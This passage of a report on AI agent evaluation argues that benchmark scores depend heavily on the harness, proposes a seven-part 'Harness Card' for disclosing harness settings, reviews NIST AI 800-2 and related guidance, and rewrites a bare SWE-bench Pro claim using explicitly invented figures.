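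They report that the variance between harnesses in their experiment was 7.8 times the variance between models, as evidence that the harness often matters at least as much as the choice between similar models. They don't claim that the ratio is universal, and their design made a large ratio likely, because they chose models that scored within a point of each other on a public coding leaderboard and built harnesses that ranged from deliberately bare to elaborate.

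Disclosing the harness matters whatever that ratio is. Even if the choice of harness moves scores by only 3 points, a reader comparing two models that are 2 points apart needs to know which harness each one used.

The proposed disclosure is a "Harness Card" with seven parts. The last column shows the settings of the full harness in the experiment:

| Part | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
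| Execution | Container, file and network access, time and step limits | Docker; 50 steps; 120 seconds per step |
| Tools | Tool list and format, error messages, errors that trigger a retry | Only tools relevant to the task; structured errors |
| Context | Size limit, compaction, retrieval, lasting memory, caching | 32,000 tokens; summaries of old steps; retrieves five earlier steps |
| Scheduling | Agent loop, stopping rule, retries, delegation, rollback | Three attempts; returns to one of the last three saved states |
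| Observability | What the harness logs, and whether others can audit failures | Full session records |
| Verification | How the harness reads output and checks the patch | Self-checks; output checks; loop detection |
| Governance | Permissions, handling of secrets, human approval | List of permitted tools |

The card's minimum fields leave out several things a reader needs, including the harness version, the system prompt, the model version and the cost. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's checklist covers all four in its five fields, which are the benchmark, the harness, the model settings, the cost and a count of failures by type.

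They scored twelve well-known benchmark papers on these fields, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 for each. The eight agent papers averaged 0.38, and four older papers on simpler tests averaged 0.66. None of the agent papers reported any cost or gave a container digest. One person did all the scoring, and some decisions were debatable, though the missing costs and digests are less open to interpretation. For example, the original SWE-bench paper got zero for its harness, but it tested models without an agent harness, so the field arguably didn't apply.

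### Secrecy, expense and fast-changing products

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that companies have strong reasons to compete on their harnesses, so developers may want to keep them secret. They can still disclose the version, limits, effort level and number of attempts without publishing code. For the system prompt, Moghadasi and Ghaderi accept a hash, a short fingerprint of the text that lets outsiders check that two scores used the same prompt, though it doesn't let them repeat the test. A developer can also support a claim about its model by running the model in an open common harness, which reveals nothing about its own harness.

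Full session records can contain a private benchmark's questions and answers, and future models could learn from them if the records were public. The tester can choose to share such records only with reviewers.

Expense is a better reason to skip reruns or a second harness than to leave out the settings, which the tester already knows and can write down with little work. Zhang and colleagues' whole experiment cost $215.79, but it used a small set of tasks and fairly cheap models. HAL's team skipped a single run that would have cost about $20,000. A tester who can't afford a second harness can still publish a score for one model-harness pair without making a claim about the model alone. Running only some of the tasks is also reasonable if the tester says which ones and how they were chosen.

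The third objection is that products change too fast for a detailed record to stay useful. But a dated record still accurately describes the version tested, and without one, nobody can tell whether a new score reflects a better model or a recent update to the harness. A standard harness would still need such records, because its maintainers would update it too.

### Official guidance

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), released draft guidance, NIST AI 800-2, on January 30, 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the practices are voluntary and apply to agents as well as language models. They cover choosing benchmarks, running them, and analyzing and reporting the results.

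The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) describes nine practices and notes that the NIST draft treats the harness as a test setting, along with stopping conditions and limits on tokens, time and cost. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) says that the draft also covers documenting settings, reporting results for individual tasks, releasing session records and qualifying claims.

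The Princeton researchers want the final version of NIST's draft to make several trials per task a basic requirement. The draft treats the number of trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The researchers ran five trials per task in their own study of 14 models. A second NIST document, AI 800-3, explains how to calculate the uncertainty in a score, but the three benchmarks it uses as examples don't test agents.

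The International Network's July 2026 guidance formally excludes agents but notes that many of its practices apply to them. It recommends keeping full logs and recording the model version, provider, code version and all settings. For agents, it refers readers to NIST AI 800-2, but the link still led to the January draft.

The UK's AI Security Institute describes a checklist that its researchers follow when they try to get the best performance from a model. It includes setting a baseline, running a pilot study and reporting both negative and positive results, and it gives advice on building a harness. It is more a description of the institute's own practice than a rule for other testers.

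### A bare claim rewritten

Suppose a company announces that "Model X scores 58% on SWE-bench Pro". Readers can't even tell whether the company used the original benchmark or SWE-Bench Pro V2, and scores on the two aren't comparable. A full account could read as follows, though every figure, version and setting in it is invented.

- Tasks: all 731 public tasks of the original SWE-bench Pro, with one attempt at each.
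- Models: Model X, version of October 12, and Model Y, version of September 30, both at high effort through their developers' own APIs, tested November 9 to 13.
- Harnesses: mini-SWE-agent 2.4.1 and OpenCode 1.9.0, with default prompts and published container digests.
- Limits: 250 steps and three hours per task.
- Access: no internet, and no repository history from after each task's starting point.
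- Setup check: another model scored 50.6% in mini-SWE-agent, against a published 51.4% in the same version. The runner failed to apply fewer than 1% of patches in every run.

| Invented results | Tasks solved | Pass rate | Trials ended by a limit | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X, mini-SWE-agent | 424 | 58.0% | 6 | $0.92 |
| Model X, mini-SWE-agent, rerun | 417 | 57.0% | 8 | $0.90 |
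| Model X, OpenCode | 439 | 60.1% | 5 | $0.71 |
| Model Y, mini-SWE-agent | 387 | 52.9% | 11 | $0.38 |
| Model Y, OpenCode | 432 | 59.1% | 7 | $0.41 |

The account also reports that in the first mini-SWE-agent runs, Model X solved 103 tasks that Model Y did not, and Model Y solved 66 that Model X did not. In OpenCode, the counts were 84 and 77. The outcomes of 97 tasks changed between Model X's two runs in mini-SWE-agent.

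Each added fact permits a conclusion that the bare claim doesn't:

| Added fact | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|
| All 731 tasks, one attempt each | The 58% doesn't come from an easier subset or from choosing the best of several attempts. |
| Versions, effort and limits | Others can attempt the same test and compare their score with this one. |
| Setup check | A major fault in the runner or the adapter for mini-SWE-agent is unlikely. |
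| No internet or later history | The model didn't look up the published fixes during the test, though it may have memorized some. |
| Rerun with 97 changed outcomes | Chance alone would move the score by more than about 2.6 points one time in twenty, so a rival's 59% is not a meaningful lead. |
| Model Y in mini-SWE-agent | Model X is better in this harness. Its lead is 5.1 points, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 8.5. |
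| Trials ended by a limit | The limits don't explain that lead. If Model Y had solved all 11 of its stopped tasks, it would still trail by 26. |
| Both models in OpenCode | The lead doesn't clearly hold in a second harness, where it is 1.0 point, with an interval of −2.4 to +4.4. |
| Cost | A buyer using OpenCode could choose Model Y, which costs 42% less per task and has a similar pass rate. |

These facts still don't show whether Model X's lead shrank from 5.1 points to 1.0 because of the second harness or by chance. Testing this requires the results of all four model-harness pairs on each task, which the tester can publish as a small file. The best score, 60.1%, is only a rough lower limit on what Model X can do, since the tester tried two harnesses and tuned neither.

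A headline can't fit all of this, but it can still be accurate: "Model X solved 58% of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks in mini-SWE-agent, 5 points more than Model Y, but the two scored about the same in OpenCode."
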